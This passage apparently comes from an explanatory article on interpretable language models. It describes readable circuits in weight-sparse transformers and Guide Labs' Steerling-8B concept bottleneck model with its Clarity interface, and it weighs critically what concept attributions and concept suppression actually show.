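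Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A detector responds to opening brackets, and an attention head averages its signal over all the tokens so far. If the average is high enough, the model writes two closing brackets. This could fail on long lists. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the list grows to 20 tokens with no new opening brackets, the average drops to 0.1 and the model wrongly writes one.

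Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit, and the full model did fail on longer lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Studies of displays have rarely tested for this kind of success, in which people look at a diagram of a model and correctly predict an error on inputs they haven't tried. But Gao and colleagues were experts, and they took about a day to interpret each of three circuits by hand, even though they had picked ones that looked simple.

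People name the neurons in these models after training, so there are no built-in concept names for information to bypass. But the names may not describe what the neurons do outside the task. When Gao and colleagues checked neurons on ordinary code, some also responded to other things. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the quotation task uses only nine of them.

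Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the best models. Making a model larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but the team could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They have also trained sparse models to imitate ordinary ones, with layers that translate between the two. This could eventually help explain existing models, but users would again be looking at a copy.

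*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of the weights in Pythia-70M, an ordinary small model.

### Concepts between the model and its answer

A concept bottleneck keeps an ordinary network but makes its last step readable. In the original version, from 2020, a network estimates a value for each concept on a list that people have chosen, then computes its answer from those values alone. A program for identifying birds might estimate wing colour and beak shape, then add up the evidence for each species. No list could cover everything people write about, so a language model also needs a channel for whatever the list leaves out.

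The company Guide Labs built a language model on this plan, called Steerling-8B. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it splits the activation h after the last layer into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for *known* concepts, which have names. The second part, u, does the same for *unknown* concepts, which the model forms for itself in training, and ε is the remainder. The score of a token y is the dot product of h with that token's row W_y in the unembedding matrix, so it splits in the same way:

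score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

In an invented example, the token "whale" has a score of 10. Named concepts such as marine life contribute 2, unknown concepts contribute 6 and the remainder contributes 2.

Madsen and colleagues stress that this split is exact, which follows from their definition of ε as whatever is left of h after subtracting k and u. The three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were random, so exactness alone proves little. The error nodes in an attribution graph guarantee a match in the same way. The explanation's value depends on how much of the score goes through the named concepts and whether the names are right.

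One of their measures, concept contribution, is the share of the score that comes from known and unknown concepts together, rather than from the remainder. For "whale" it would be 80%, although the named concepts supply only 20%. Unknown concepts far outnumber known ones, and they are trained to capture everything the known ones miss. A high figure therefore doesn't mean that users can read most of what produced the answer.

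A named concept can also carry hidden information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable named "sports" that also carries information about gender. The calculated contribution of "sports" would still be correct, but the name would describe only part of what the variable represents. To make this less likely, training sometimes replaces the model's estimates of concept strengths with the correct labels, which contain no extra information. It does so less often as training goes on, because the finished model has to rely on its own estimates. A further penalty makes the unknown concepts less likely to duplicate the known ones.

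The labels come from other models. An automated system called Atlas collected tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. A program based on a small Qwen model then marked which concepts occur in each of about 11 billion passages. On a scale of 1 to 5, people who saw a concept's characteristic words gave Atlas's names an average rating of 3.98 and names written by other people 3.50. Steerling learned to use the concepts because these labels shaped it during training, unlike the labels in a feature catalogue. But the labels apply to whole passages, so Steerling had to learn which tokens each concept belongs to.

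All of this happens after the last layer, so the concepts might show that "Texas" raised the score of "Austin", but they wouldn't show how earlier layers got from Dallas to Texas. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

The concept module seems to reduce capability only modestly. The team trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computing power, and the models with it were worse by a small, constant amount. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a shorter web page with the same title, compares Steerling with six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, and the others range from 48.2 to 67.3. Those six models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Steerling would fare against the models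 of late 2026.

Outsiders can use Steerling through Clarity, a chat website that Guide Labs opened to invited users in June 2026. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) ask it about African animals. A panel beside the reply lists its main concepts, such as wildlife, and clicking part of the reply shows the concepts behind that part. The panel also lists similar passages from the training data. Madsen and colleagues note that these passages resemble the reply but did not necessarily cause it.

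Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept and compare the replies. Strengthening "Marine Sea Life" adds many fish to an answer about African animals. In another demonstration, Plant and Guo ask for a description of a computer scientist, and the model describes a man. When they suppress a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the description becomes gender-neutral, and they conclude that the chatbot is now more suitable for helping with hiring.

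That conclusion is doubtful because of how suppression works. The program pushes the activations away from the concept, but it also directly lowers the score of every token the concept favours, so the model could stop writing words such as "he" and "man" while still treating computer scientists as male. A better test would be to give the model the same job application under a man's name and a woman's name, with and without suppression, and see whether its ratings differ.
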